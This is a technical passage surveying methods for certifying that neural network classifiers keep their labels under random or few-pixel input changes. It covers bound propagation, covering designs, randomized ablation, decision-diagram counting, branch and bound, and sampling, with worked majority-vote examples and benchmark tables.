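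A second theorem, about computing the network, assumes that a training program can read its data to any finite precision it requests, but never exactly, and that it must work whichever approximations it receives. For some training sets, a network that minimises the training error exists, but no randomized program can compute its outputs on the training data with a success probability above 1/2. The shortcut helps to explain why. No small network can fit the data if the second coordinate is always exactly zero, but one can if the value is positive. A program that reads only finitely many digits can never rule out a smaller positive value. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that computers round even simple fractions such as 1/3. The assumption is less natural for image files, whose pixel values are whole numbers that a program can read exactly.

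In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) found a case in which the architecture doesn't cause the instability. For n input coordinates, the first hidden layer has at least 2n units, and the output is a hard step between 0 and 1. The network in the proof returns 1 inside a small cube and 0 outside it, and nearly half of the data can lie at the cube's corners, exactly on the decision boundary. If small random noise changes all n coordinates, a corner point stays inside only if every coordinate moves inward, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Random changes are therefore almost as harmful as deliberately chosen ones, unlike in the networks that Sutton and colleagues tested.

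An unstable network and one that is stable at every data point can have the same architecture, arbitrarily close weights, and no errors on the same data. Comparing their training and test errors therefore doesn't distinguish them, but testing a few randomly changed copies of one corner point would quickly reveal the instability.

A network certified as stable on the available data may also be unstable on new data. For some data distributions, a network is very likely to be stable at every training and test point but has a probability of j/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being unstable at a future one, where n is the number of input variables and j depends on the distribution. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising this risk would require certifying a number of points that grows exponentially with n. When j is small, however, the failures are too rare to matter much. With n = 784 and j = 1, the probability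 is about 1 in 10²³⁶. A larger j makes failures more common, but also easier to find with a smaller test set.

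## Worst-case certificates when only some inputs may change

Suppose a verifier proves that changing k or fewer coordinates of an input to any permitted values cannot alter the label. The stability rate at that input is then 1 under every perturbation distribution that makes only such changes.

Such a proof is also useful when more than k coordinates might change. The label is certain to stay the same whenever at most k of them do, so

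s(x) ≥ Pr( at most k coordinates change )

For the majority vote with seven ones, k is 2. With independent flips at rate 1/3, the bound is 0.38, while the true rate is 0.73. The bound is lower because it counts every case with three or more flips as a failure, and many of those are harmless.

For image classifiers, the main obstacle is the number of cases. A small greyscale image with 784 pixels has about 2.4 × 10¹² possible sets of five pixels. At a thousand sets per second, checking them all would take 77 years. Each set also needs a proof rather than a single run of the network, because its pixels can take any brightness between black and white.

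### Propagating bounds through a network

Interval bound propagation is the name for the simple method in the two-input example, which tracks the lowest and highest value of every unit over a box. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller. This small network has four inputs between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = ReLU(3*x1 + 2*x2 - x3)
h2 = ReLU(x3 + 2*x4)
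F  = h1 - h2 - 0.5        label 1 if F > 0, otherwise label 0
```

At the input (1, 1, 0, 0), h1 is 5, h2 is 0 and F is 4.5, so the label is 1. We want to prove that changing any one coordinate leaves the label at 1.

If only x1 can change, h1 lies between 2 and 5 and h2 stays at 0, so F is at least 1.5. The same calculation for each of the other three coordinates gives a minimum of 2.5, which completes the proof.

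For an input with hundreds of pixels, a single calculation covering all of them would be better. But any coordinate might be the one that changes, so the smallest box containing all the permitted inputs is the whole input space. F can fall to −3.5 in that box, so a calculation over it cannot prove that the output is stable.

A better method uses the limit on the number of changes. Changing x1, x2, x3 or x4 can lower the first sum by at most 3, 2, 1 or 0, respectively. If only k coordinates change, the sum falls by at most the total of the k largest of these amounts. If one coordinate changes, h1 is therefore at least 2. By the same rule, h2 is at most 2, so F is at least −0.5.

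This is much closer, but still not a proof. The calculation changes x1 to lower h1 and x4 to raise h2, although only one of them can change.

Linear bound propagation can avoid much of this error by keeping a formula for each unit instead of just a range. In our example, neither sum can become negative after one change, so the ReLUs have no effect and F equals 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5. One change lowers this by at most 3, so F is at least 1.5, which is the exact minimum. If a sum could be on either side of zero, the verifier has to bound the ReLU above and below with straight lines, which makes the final bounds looser.

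Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, extended the rule of the k largest amounts to colour pixels and to any range of values. They proved that it gives the exact minimum of a linear function over all permitted changes. They also tried a simpler rule that multiplies the largest amount by k. For two changes in our network, the simpler rule lowers the first sum by 6 instead of 5, as if x1 could fall to −1.

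The simpler rule corresponds to a slightly larger set of inputs. The extra volume is negligible when there are many pixels, but the simpler rule gave much worse bounds in tests. For five or more changed pixels, its bounds were even worse than those for a plain box.

Even the better rule usually fails on real networks when it has to cover the whole image at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it with a single changed pixel, on images that an exact verifier had already proved stable. It proved 94 of 97 cases on a fully connected network for handwritten digits, 136 of 376 on four convolutional networks for the same task, and none of 219 on networks that classify clothing or colour photographs.

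### Covering many sets with one proof

If no change to a set of 50 pixels alters the label, then changing any five of those pixels doesn't alter it either. One proof about the 50 pixels therefore replaces about 2.1 million proofs about sets of five. A covering design is a collection of larger sets such that every set of k coordinates lies inside at least one of them.

The majority vote of nine is small enough to show the method in full. There are 36 pairs of coordinates, and we can put the coordinates in a grid:

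```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

The three rows, three columns and six diagonals give 12 sets of three coordinates. Diagonals wrap around at the edges, so 2, 6 and 7 form one diagonal. Every pair of coordinates lies in exactly one of the 12 sets.

In our input, coordinates 8 and 9 are the zeros. Seven of the 12 sets contain at least one of them. Changing every coordinate in such a set removes at most two ones, which leaves a total of at least 5, so these seven sets pass. The other five sets contain only ones, and changing all three would alter the label. We split each of these into its three pairs, and all 15 pairs pass. The proof takes 27 checks instead of 36.

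The saving is much larger for images. A simple count gives the minimum number of sets needed to cover every choice of five pixels out of 784:

| Pixels in each set | Minimum number of sets |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 trillion |
| 50 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 32,000 |
| 200 | 961 |

Actual coverings need more sets than this because the sets overlap. Stability is also harder to prove for larger sets, since more pixels can change at once. The best size depends on the network and the image.

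Calzone, a verifier published in 2023, chooses the sizes by sampling. It tries random sets of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes, then picks the sizes with the lowest expected total time. When the proof fails for a set, Calzone covers that set with smaller ones. If the proof fails for a set of only k pixels, Calzone uses an exact solver, which represents whether each ReLU is on or off as a binary variable.

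Calzone handled up to five changed pixels, usually within minutes, though the hardest cases took hours. An exact solver given the whole problem was already too slow for three pixels.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which allows the sets in one covering to differ in size. CoVerD predicts the mix of set sizes in each candidate covering to estimate which covering would be fastest.

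Both tools originally proved more than they needed to, because they let every pixel in a large set change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen modified CoVerD to allow only k changes within each set, using the rule of the k largest amounts, so larger sets passed verification. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, the modified version was between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These runs used eight GPUs, with a limit of five hours per image.

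*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to split the problem. When up to five pixels may change, the tool can create a separate case for each pixel, in which that pixel and at most four others may change. A 784-pixel image has only 784 such cases, and together they cover every choice of five pixels.

Most pixels have little influence on the label. When the chosen pixel is one of these, only four of the five changes can fall on the most influential pixels, so the bound is tighter. If a case still fails, FocusBranch singles out a second pixel and allows three changes elsewhere, and so on. It can also split cases using covering designs, and it samples some cases first to decide where to start. On one network, it certified 61 of 70 images using both kinds of splitting, 56 using only covering designs and 49 by only singling out pixels.

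### How many pixels the proofs cover

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 image classifiers with between 384 and 34,688 neurons. The time limit was 30 minutes per image for most networks, on a machine with four GPUs. Twelve of the networks classify 784-pixel images of digits or clothing, and these are the combined results for all of them except the largest:

| Changed pixels (k) | Changed fraction | Images with no known attack | Proved by FocusBranch | Proved by improved CoVerD |
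|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 0.51% | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 0.64% | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 0.77% | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 cases with five pixels. In the five-pixel cases, successful FocusBranch proofs averaged 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. Part of FocusBranch's advantage over CoVerD comes from running many checks in parallel on a GPU. This parallelism matters most for convolutional networks, where FocusBranch made less use of singled-out pixels.

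The success rates are lower if we include images with known attacks. The 11 networks in the table classified 1,058 test images correctly. With six changed pixels, FocusBranch proved stability for 35 percent of these, and a search for attacks had already succeeded on 39 percent. The remaining 26 percent were unresolved.

Deng and colleagues tested the other two networks on ten images each, allowing three pixels to change. On the largest network, FocusBranch proved the output stable for eight of the nine images with no known attack, taking 13 minutes on average. On a network for colour photographs with 1,024 pixels, it did so for four of five.

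Certification results for one trained network may not carry over to another with the same design. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points, but at one perturbation size, the share of images with a certificate averaged 54 percent with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

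Those certificates allow a tiny change to every pixel, so the variation could differ for large changes to a few pixels. Le and Cao also argue against simply choosing the seed with the best certified share, because a network that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. They are right about predicting future performance, but a proof for a particular network and input remains valid however the developer chose the seed.

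### From changed pixels to fault rates

Six pixels are 0.77 percent of a 784-pixel image. If each pixel changes independently with probability 0.01, about eight change on average, and six or fewer change only 33 percent of the time. A certificate for six pixels therefore guarantees a stability rate of only 0.33.

To guarantee a stability rate of 0.99, the certificate would have to cover 15 pixels at this fault rate and nearly 100 at a fault rate of 10 percent. The existing certificates are good enough for rare faults. If each pixel fails with probability 0.001, a six-pixel certificate guarantees a stability rate above 0.9999.

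Faster verifiers can't close the gap at higher fault rates, because the certificates would often be false. This is a more immediate limit than the NP-completeness of the general problem. In Deng and colleagues' test, attacks that change six or fewer pixels already succeed on 39 percent of the correctly classified images. Changing the output of De Palma and colleagues' trained networks took only about ten chosen flips on average, so a 15-pixel certificate would usually be impossible for them too.

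General verifiers are more useful when we know in advance which coordinates can change. If only three particular sensors are unreliable, the permitted inputs form a single box, and the verifier doesn't have to search through all the other sets of three. The contest benchmark with 2 to 16 perturbed sensor inputs is much closer to this case.

In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, every tool runs on standard cloud hardware with settings supplied by its developers. α,β-CROWN has won every edition since 2021. It can handle much larger networks than those in the FocusBranch experiments, but a single box query doesn't establish whether the output is stable for every possible choice of k pixels.

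### Voting over incomplete copies

Another approach is to change the classifier into one that is easier to certify. Randomized smoothing does this by running a network on many randomly altered copies of an input and returning the most common label. The combined system is called a smoothed classifier, and the network inside it is called the base network.

For changed coordinates, a suitable alteration is to hide most of the input. Levine and Feizi proposed this method, called randomized ablation, in 2020. The certificate follows from a counting argument:

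1. Keep m of the n pixels, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a marker for "missing". Let p be the probability that the base network returns label A for such a copy.
2. Now let an adversary change any k pixels of the original image. If none of them is among the m kept pixels, the copy is exactly the same as before, and so is its label.
3. Out of C(n, m) ways to choose the kept pixels, C(n − k, m) avoid all the changed ones. The probability that a copy includes at least one changed pixel is therefore

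Δ = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

4. Changing the k pixels can raise or lower any label's share of the votes by at most Δ. If p is greater than ½ + Δ, label A keeps more than half the votes, and the smoothed classifier still returns it.

For n = 784, m = 45 and k = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the certificate requires label A to have more than about 88 percent of the votes. It covers every choice of eight pixels and every value they could take. The argument doesn't depend on how the base network works, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation.

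The majority vote of nine is an example. Suppose the base network sees one randomly chosen coordinate and returns its value. The smoothed classifier is then the majority vote, and at our input label 1 gets 7/9 of the votes. With m = 1, Δ is k/9. The certificate holds for two changes, because 7/9 is greater than ½ + 2/9. It fails for three, and three flips can in fact change the label, so the method gives the exact answer here.

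In general, even a unanimous vote does not give a certificate if Δ reaches ½. With 45 of 784 pixels kept, the certificate therefore covers at most 11 changed pixels, or 1.4 percent. At a 1 percent fault rate, the number of failed pixels is 11 or fewer about 90 percent of the time, so the smoothed classifier's guaranteed stability rate is at most about 90 percent.

Certifying a larger fraction requires hiding more of the image. For large inputs, Δ is close to 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ, where q is the changed fraction. This gives an upper limit on the number of coordinates that the base network can see:

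| Changed fraction (q) | Most coordinates the base network can see |
|---|---|
| 1% | 68 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3 |

These limits hardly depend on the size of the input. To certify a 10 percent change, the base network has to recognise an image from six pixels, whether the image has 784 pixels or a million. Relying on six inputs could work for sensors that all measure the same thing, but it is unrealistic for most photographs.

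### Objections to smoothing

Deng and colleagues object that smoothing changes how a classifier produces its output and requires much more computation for each prediction. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network, run once on the full image, may still change its label after a single pixel changes.

This objection is decisive if the developer must certify an existing network and is not allowed to replace it. Otherwise, the developer can deploy the smoothed classifier, and the certificate then applies to the system people use. The evaluation should then use the smoothed classifier's accuracy and running time, which are both usually worse than those of the base network on complete inputs.

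Certifying against larger changes lowers accuracy because it requires more noise or more hidden pixels, which makes images harder to recognise. Using the same amount for every image lowers accuracy further. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose the noise level separately for each image. Their method adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and certifies that the label stays the same for all images within a given distance, or radius, of the original.

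If the noise is chosen separately, a small change to the image could alter the chosen noise level and invalidate the certificate. Sun and colleagues prevent this with a second smoothed classifier, which selects the noise level and certifies that its choice is stable. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total permitted chance of error is the sum of the two permitted chances.

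On CIFAR-10 photographs, this method's relative improvement over earlier methods with adjustable noise was 15.6 percent at radius 0.5, 20.0 percent at 0.75 and 15.7 percent at 1.0. It needs about 60 percent more computation than standard smoothing to classify an image.

The same idea should work for randomized ablation. If the choice of m is certified to stay the same under k changes, the ordinary certificate for that m still applies. But Sun and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise, and their certified radii are small compared with the change possible when a pixel can take any value. With colour values between 0 and 1, turning one black pixel white moves the image a distance of √3 (about 1.73), which a certificate with radius 1 doesn't cover.

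The other main drawback is the need for sampling. There are more than 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to count every vote. In practice, a program estimates the vote share from random copies, so the certificate is statistical and has a small chance α of being wrong.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, argue that running the network thousands of times to certify each image is wasteful when most inputs are not under attack. They replace the certificate with a test that needs much less computation, such as checking whether the network's top score on one noisy copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of unlabelled images.

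Their results for ImageNet photographs use Gaussian noise and a radius of 0.14:

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | For each image |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 | Average over images |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 829 | Average over images |

The quick test takes one run, and the other 50 runs in the second row determine the label. The guarantee is that, on average, the test will approve a changed prediction for at most 5 percent of future inputs. This average is also taken over the random choice of images used to set the threshold, so the rate for a particular threshold can be higher.

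The saving therefore comes with a much weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that it doesn't apply separately to any particular input, class or group of inputs. An operator who processes millions of similar images may accept an average error rate, but the average doesn't replace a certificate for a single safety-critical sensor record, because the failures could be concentrated on records of that kind.

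## Proving a bound on the probability without sampling

A worst-case certificate for k changes gives only a weak bound on the stability rate, because it treats every larger change as a failure. To get a better bound, we have to measure how many changes are harmful. A program can count them exactly for some small networks. Other methods compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the stability rate, or estimate the count to within a stated factor with a small chance of error.

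### Counting with a decision diagram

A decision diagram is a flow chart for classifying an input one coordinate at a time. Each node has one arrow for the value 0 and another for 1, and every path ends at a label. A naive diagram for nine coordinates has a separate path for each of the 512 possible inputs.

In the majority vote, only the counts of ones and zeros so far matter, so all paths with the same counts can share a node. The label is whichever value reaches five first, so the diagram needs only 25 nodes, one for each combination of zero to four ones and zero to four zeros.

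To count the inputs within three flips of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), we add the number of flips so far to the tally. There are 64 ways to flip at most three of the seven ones, but after the first seven coordinates they lead to only four nodes:

| Ones flipped | Ways to reach the node | Ways to finish | Inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 63 | 1 |
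| 3 | 35 | 1 | 35 | 0 |

The label changes for 35 of the 130 inputs, which matches the earlier count. To get the count for exactly three flips, we subtract the count for up to two flips from the count for up to three. When flips are independent, each with probability q, we add up probabilities instead of counts, multiplying by q along each arrow that represents a flip and by 1 − q along every other arrow.

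Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) automated this in *BDD4BNN* for binarized networks, whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1. Each hidden unit outputs +1 if enough of its inputs match its weights, so its diagram looks much like the one above. The program combines the diagrams of all the units in a layer, then joins the layers by eliminating the hidden values. This leaves one diagram per label that depends only on the input coordinates. To save work, the program considers only inputs in a chosen region, such as those within k flips, and only the hidden values that those inputs can produce.

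The tests used handwritten digits reduced to black and white pixels. These are average times over ten images, with limits of eight hours and 128 gigabytes of memory:

| Inputs | Units in each hidden layer | Up to 2 flips | Up to 4 flips | Up to 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 5.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 12 seconds | 17 seconds | 3.1 hours, 1 image unfinished |
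| 100 | 50 | 0.25 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 4.9 hours, 5 images unfinished |
| 100 | 100 | 0.65 seconds | 11 minutes | out of memory on all 10 |

There are about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ inputs within six flips of a 784-pixel image, so an exact count in four minutes is impressive. The width of the layers affects the difficulty of exact counting more than the number of inputs does. A layer of 100 units computes 100 functions of the same coordinates, and two paths can generally share a node only if they match in everything that still affects any of those units.

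The published percentages compare the network's output on each altered image with the correct label instead of with its output on the original image, so they are not violation rates. One network misclassified 45 percent of the inputs within two flips on average, but it had already misclassified six of the ten unaltered images. The diagrams contain enough information to compute the violation rate too.

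At least one of the published figures also appears to be wrong. For a network with 100 inputs, one table gives the average share of wrong labels within four flips as 97 percent. Another result puts the share at no more than 3 percent for four of the ten images, which would keep the average below 70 percent. A mistake in the program or the write-up could explain the discrepancy, even if the counting method is exact in theory.

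### Splitting the input space

Diagrams work well when each coordinate has few possible values. For real-valued inputs, we can apply branch and bound to the input space and add up the probabilities of the pieces.

Suppose two inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the output stays the same as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5. We first split the square into quarters. In three of them the sum never exceeds 1.5, so the stability rate is at least 0.75. The top right quarter is undecided, so the upper bound is still 1. Splitting that quarter again gives this picture:

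```
x2
1.0 +-------+---+---+
    |       | ? | C |
    |   S   +---+---+      S = output stays the same
    |       | S | ? |      C = output changes
0.5 +-------+---+---+      ? = undecided
    |       |       |
    |   S   |   S   |
    |       |       |
0.0 +-------+-------+
   0.0     0.5     1.0  x1
```

Each small square has probability 0.0625. One of them raises the lower bound to 0.8125, and another reduces the upper bound to 0.9375. The true value is 0.875.

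Each further round halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided squares. With n inputs that all affect the output, halving the gap multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 16 for five inputs and 512 for ten.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, built a general algorithm on this idea:

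1. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use linear bound propagation to bound the network's output over each box.
3. If the output has the desired property everywhere in a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it has the property nowhere in the box, subtract the probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes along one coordinate and start again.

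Both bounds are valid after every round, so a user can stop at any time. Boetius and colleagues also proved that the bounds converge to the true probability if inputs land exactly on the decision boundary with probability zero and the splitting rule keeps splitting every coordinate. The rule that worked best in their experiments is not guaranteed to keep splitting every coordinate, but a variant that regularly splits the longest side is, and it performed about as well.

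One test used ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for preventing collisions between crewless aircraft. Each has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The question was how often a network breaks a safety rule when its inputs are uniform over a given region:

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time an earlier tool took to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
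| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Ten seconds are enough to prove that each rate is below 5 percent, but after an hour the bounds on the second network still differ by more than a factor of three. The new algorithm ran on an old desktop computer without a graphics processor, while the earlier tool ran on better hardware.

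A second test changed only two of the five inputs, by up to 5 percent of their range, and calculated how often each of the five possible outputs occurred. The 125 problems took 21 seconds each on average and 209 seconds at most. An earlier program took 33 minutes on average for problems of this kind.

### Splitting on which coordinates change

None of these tests flipped a random subset of many coordinates, but the same algorithm could handle that case. We give each coordinate a switch z that is 1 if the coordinate changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the coordinate's original value is x, which is fixed and binary, its new value is x + z(1 − 2x). This is linear in z, so one extra layer in front of the network can turn the switches into inputs. The algorithm then splits on whether a particular coordinate changes.

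The method also needs the probability of each branch. Suppose a branch fixes *a* coordinates as changed and *b* as unchanged. If each coordinate flips independently with probability *q*, the branch has probability *q*ᵃ(1 − *q*)ᵇ. If exactly *k* of the *n* coordinates flip, chosen uniformly at random, it has probability C(*n* − *a* − *b*, *k* − *a*)/C(*n*, *k*).

For the majority vote with independent flips at rate 1/3, we can first split into cases by how many of the seven ones stay unflipped. If at least five do, the label must stay the same. If two or fewer do, the label must change, because even flipping both zeros gives a total of at most 4. These cases prove that the stability rate is between 0.57 and 0.95. Splitting on the two zeros as well makes both bounds equal to the exact value, 0.73.

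Unlike a decision diagram, this method doesn't merge branches with the same tally, so it needs more computation for the majority vote. But it works with arbitrary weights and gives useful bounds even while many branches are undecided.

Boetius and colleagues tested small numbers of discrete inputs on networks that predict income from census data. They compared how often such a network gives a favourable prediction for two groups of people. The proof took less than 30 minutes with seven input variables but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. Enlarging the network hardly affected the time, even with 10,000 units in one layer, but the larger networks weren't more accurate and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

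### Better places to split

Li and colleagues, whose method handles Gaussian noise, choose the splits by running the network on samples and looking for those near the decision boundary. They then fit a regression tree, a set of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and use its tests to split the space into boxes. The samples affect only the position of the splits. The method still uses bound propagation to prove each box safe or unsafe, so the final bounds are certain.

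On nine ACAS Xu networks, this took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 between the bounds. Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, didn't finish within two hours on any of them. This comparison probably overstates the progress, since Boetius and colleagues had already found a better splitting rule.

The results were worse for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. In four tests, the final gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 leaves the probability of a safe output largely unknown. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly as inputs are added.

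*BaB-prob* splits on hidden units instead of inputs. Each split separates the cases where a ReLU's sum is negative from those where it isn't. Once a branch fixes the sign of every ReLU's sum, the network is linear there, so no gap remains. The best worst-case verifiers also split on hidden units, because this works much better for networks with many inputs.

The probability of a box is a simple product if the inputs are independent. But a branch in *BaB-prob* contains the inputs that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and there is usually no simple formula for the probability that many inequalities hold at once. The experiments therefore used random samples to estimate these probabilities. The method's theorem guarantees certainty when the probabilities are exact, but the experimental results are statistical certificates, with confidence above 99.99 percent in nearly all cases.

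### Bounds from a single calculation

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses bound propagation, without any splitting, to find a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin within a box around a given input. The margin is the original label's score minus another label's score. Whenever the linear function is positive, the margin is too, so the probability that the linear function is positive is a lower bound on the probability that the original label scores higher than the other one.

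A linear function of random inputs is just a weighted sum of random numbers. If the noise is Gaussian, the sum is Gaussian as well, and its probability of being positive has a simple formula. (Gaussian noise can leave the box, so a full proof has to allow for that.) If the noise is bounded and independent across coordinates, a concentration inequality limits how far the sum is likely to fall below its mean. Hoeffding's inequality is the standard example. If term i varies over a range of width wᵢ, the sum falls at least t below its mean with probability at most

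exp( −2t² / Σ wᵢ² )

In the majority vote with seven ones and independent flips at rate 0.1, the mean total is 6.5. The label changes if the total is 4 or less, which is at least 2.5 below the mean. The nine terms each have width 1, so the violation rate is at most exp(−12.5/9), or 0.25. This proves a stability rate of at least 0.75; the true rate is 0.98. The bound improves rapidly as the number of coordinates grows. For a vote with 700 ones among 900 coordinates, the same calculation bounds the violation rate below 10⁻³⁸.

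Weng and colleagues assume that the noise has mean zero. Noise from flips has a nonzero mean because a flip can only lower a one or raise a zero, but we can use the actual mean instead, as in this example.

The majority vote is an unusually good case because it is linear. For a linear function with 784 equally important inputs and independent noise of the same size in each, tolerating a violation rate of 0.0001 would let Hoeffding's inequality certify noise about 6.5 times as large as a worst-case proof can. On real networks, Weng and colleagues certified noise at most 79 percent larger than a worst-case proof could for small networks, and at most 33 percent larger for large ones. Their linear function has to stay below the margin everywhere in the box, including corners that random noise almost never reaches, so it becomes less accurate as the box grows. This is a serious problem for random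 flips, because the box has to contain every possible input.

In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) need even less information about the noise, only its mean and covariance. They construct an ellipsoid that contains the altered input with probability at least p, and then try to prove that the output is safe throughout it. If they succeed, the output is safe with probability at least p.

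To prove this, the method replaces each ReLU, y = max(0, x), with the conditions y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. It then uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to search for a weighted combination of these conditions that implies the result.

The ellipsoid can be fairly small if the noise is Gaussian. For other noise, it comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality that must hold for every distribution with the same mean and covariance, and this makes it far too large for random flips. If n bits flip independently at rate q and the tolerated violation rate is ε, the ellipsoid is a ball with squared radius nq(1 − q)/ε around the mean of the altered inputs. For q below one half, the farthest input has every bit flipped and is at a squared distance of n(1 − q)² from the mean. The ball therefore contains every binary input whenever ε is at most q/(1 − q). At a 1 percent flip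 rate, proving 99 percent stability by this method would require showing that the label is the same for every binary input.

### Approximate counts with a confidence level

Baluta and colleagues' counting tool, NPAQ, has a small chance of error. It translates a binarized network into a logical formula whose solutions are the harmful changes, and estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity conditions, such as "the sum of x₂, x₅ and x₇ is odd". Each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once only a few are left, a solver can list them, and the tool doubles their number once for each condition. In the majority vote, two conditions would leave about 9 of the 35 harmful ways to flip three coordinates, giving an estimate of 36.

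If N is the true count and N′ is the estimate, the guarantee is

Pr( N/(1 + τ) ≤ N′ ≤ (1 + τ)N ) ≥ 1 − α

The user chooses τ and α. The probability comes from the random parity conditions, not from drawing random inputs. Because the error is relative, the guarantee is meaningful even when harmful changes are extremely rare.

Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ's estimates with their exact counts, using τ = 0.8 and α = 0.2. At these settings, an estimate should be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count at least 80 percent of the time. Of the 115 estimates, 89 (77 percent) were that close. The guarantee implies at least 92 on average, but a shortfall of three could easily be chance. The decision diagrams were 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, depending on the network and the number of flips.

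Marzari and colleagues' CountingProVe works on ordinary networks with real-valued inputs and gives a one-sided guarantee. It splits the input region in two, keeps one half at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact method. After s splits, it multiplies the exact result by 2ˢ to estimate the total amount of violating input, then divides by a safety factor of 2^β. It repeats the whole procedure t times and reports the smallest answer.

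That answer is a valid lower bound on the violation rate with probability at least 1 − 2^(−βt). Each piece with s splits is the one that remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the estimates are correct on average before the division. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number exceeds 2^β times its mean with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest answer is too high only if all t answers are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of error is less than 1 percent.

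CountingProVe uses samples to choose splits that divide the violations about equally. This makes the estimates vary less, but the guarantee holds even if the splits are uneven. For a stability certificate, we need a lower bound on the number of harmless changes rather than violations, and we can get one by applying the same procedure to the harmless changes.

### Where the methods stop working

The tests in *BaB-prob* compare several of these methods on the same problems. The task was to decide within two minutes whether the output is stable with probability at least 0.95 under small Gaussian noise. The table shows the percentage of problems that each method solved:

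| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | Splitting inputs | Splitting hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Colour photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues (fourth column) is the best of the three on ACAS Xu but does worse than splitting on hidden units when there are many inputs. It still solved between 37 and 90 percent of the problems on each of six fully connected networks for colour photographs, apparently because the first few boxes were often enough. PROVEN takes a fraction of a second, but its linear bounds become looser with every layer. Splitting on hidden units works best with many inputs, but it relies on samples. The semidefinite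 method ran out of memory or time in the main experiments. Its central matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, which makes the matrix too large to handle on wide networks.

Exact counting is limited instead by how many coordinates may change. When every coordinate could flip, the decision diagrams took three hours for a network with 36 inputs and more than eight hours for one with 64. In its comparison with the diagrams, NPAQ ran out of time on 5 of the 120 problems, all with three or four flips. The tests that allowed flips anywhere in a 784-pixel image stopped at six flips, which is less than one percent of the pixels.

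## Certificates from random sampling

Random sampling works on any network we can run. We draw a change from the perturbation distribution, apply it to the input, run the network and note whether the label stays the same. We repeat this N times independently and estimate the stability rate as the share of runs that kept the label. We don't need to analyze the network's weights or layers, so the method still works on networks that are far too large for the tools that compute proven probability bounds. However, an unlucky set of draws can give a wrong answer.

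### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. Each run adds 1 or 0 to the count of unchanged labels, so the count falls at least Nε below its mean with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). It is too high by as much with at most the same probability. The estimated rate is therefore within ε of the true one, except with probability at most α, if

N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this takes about 38,000 runs.

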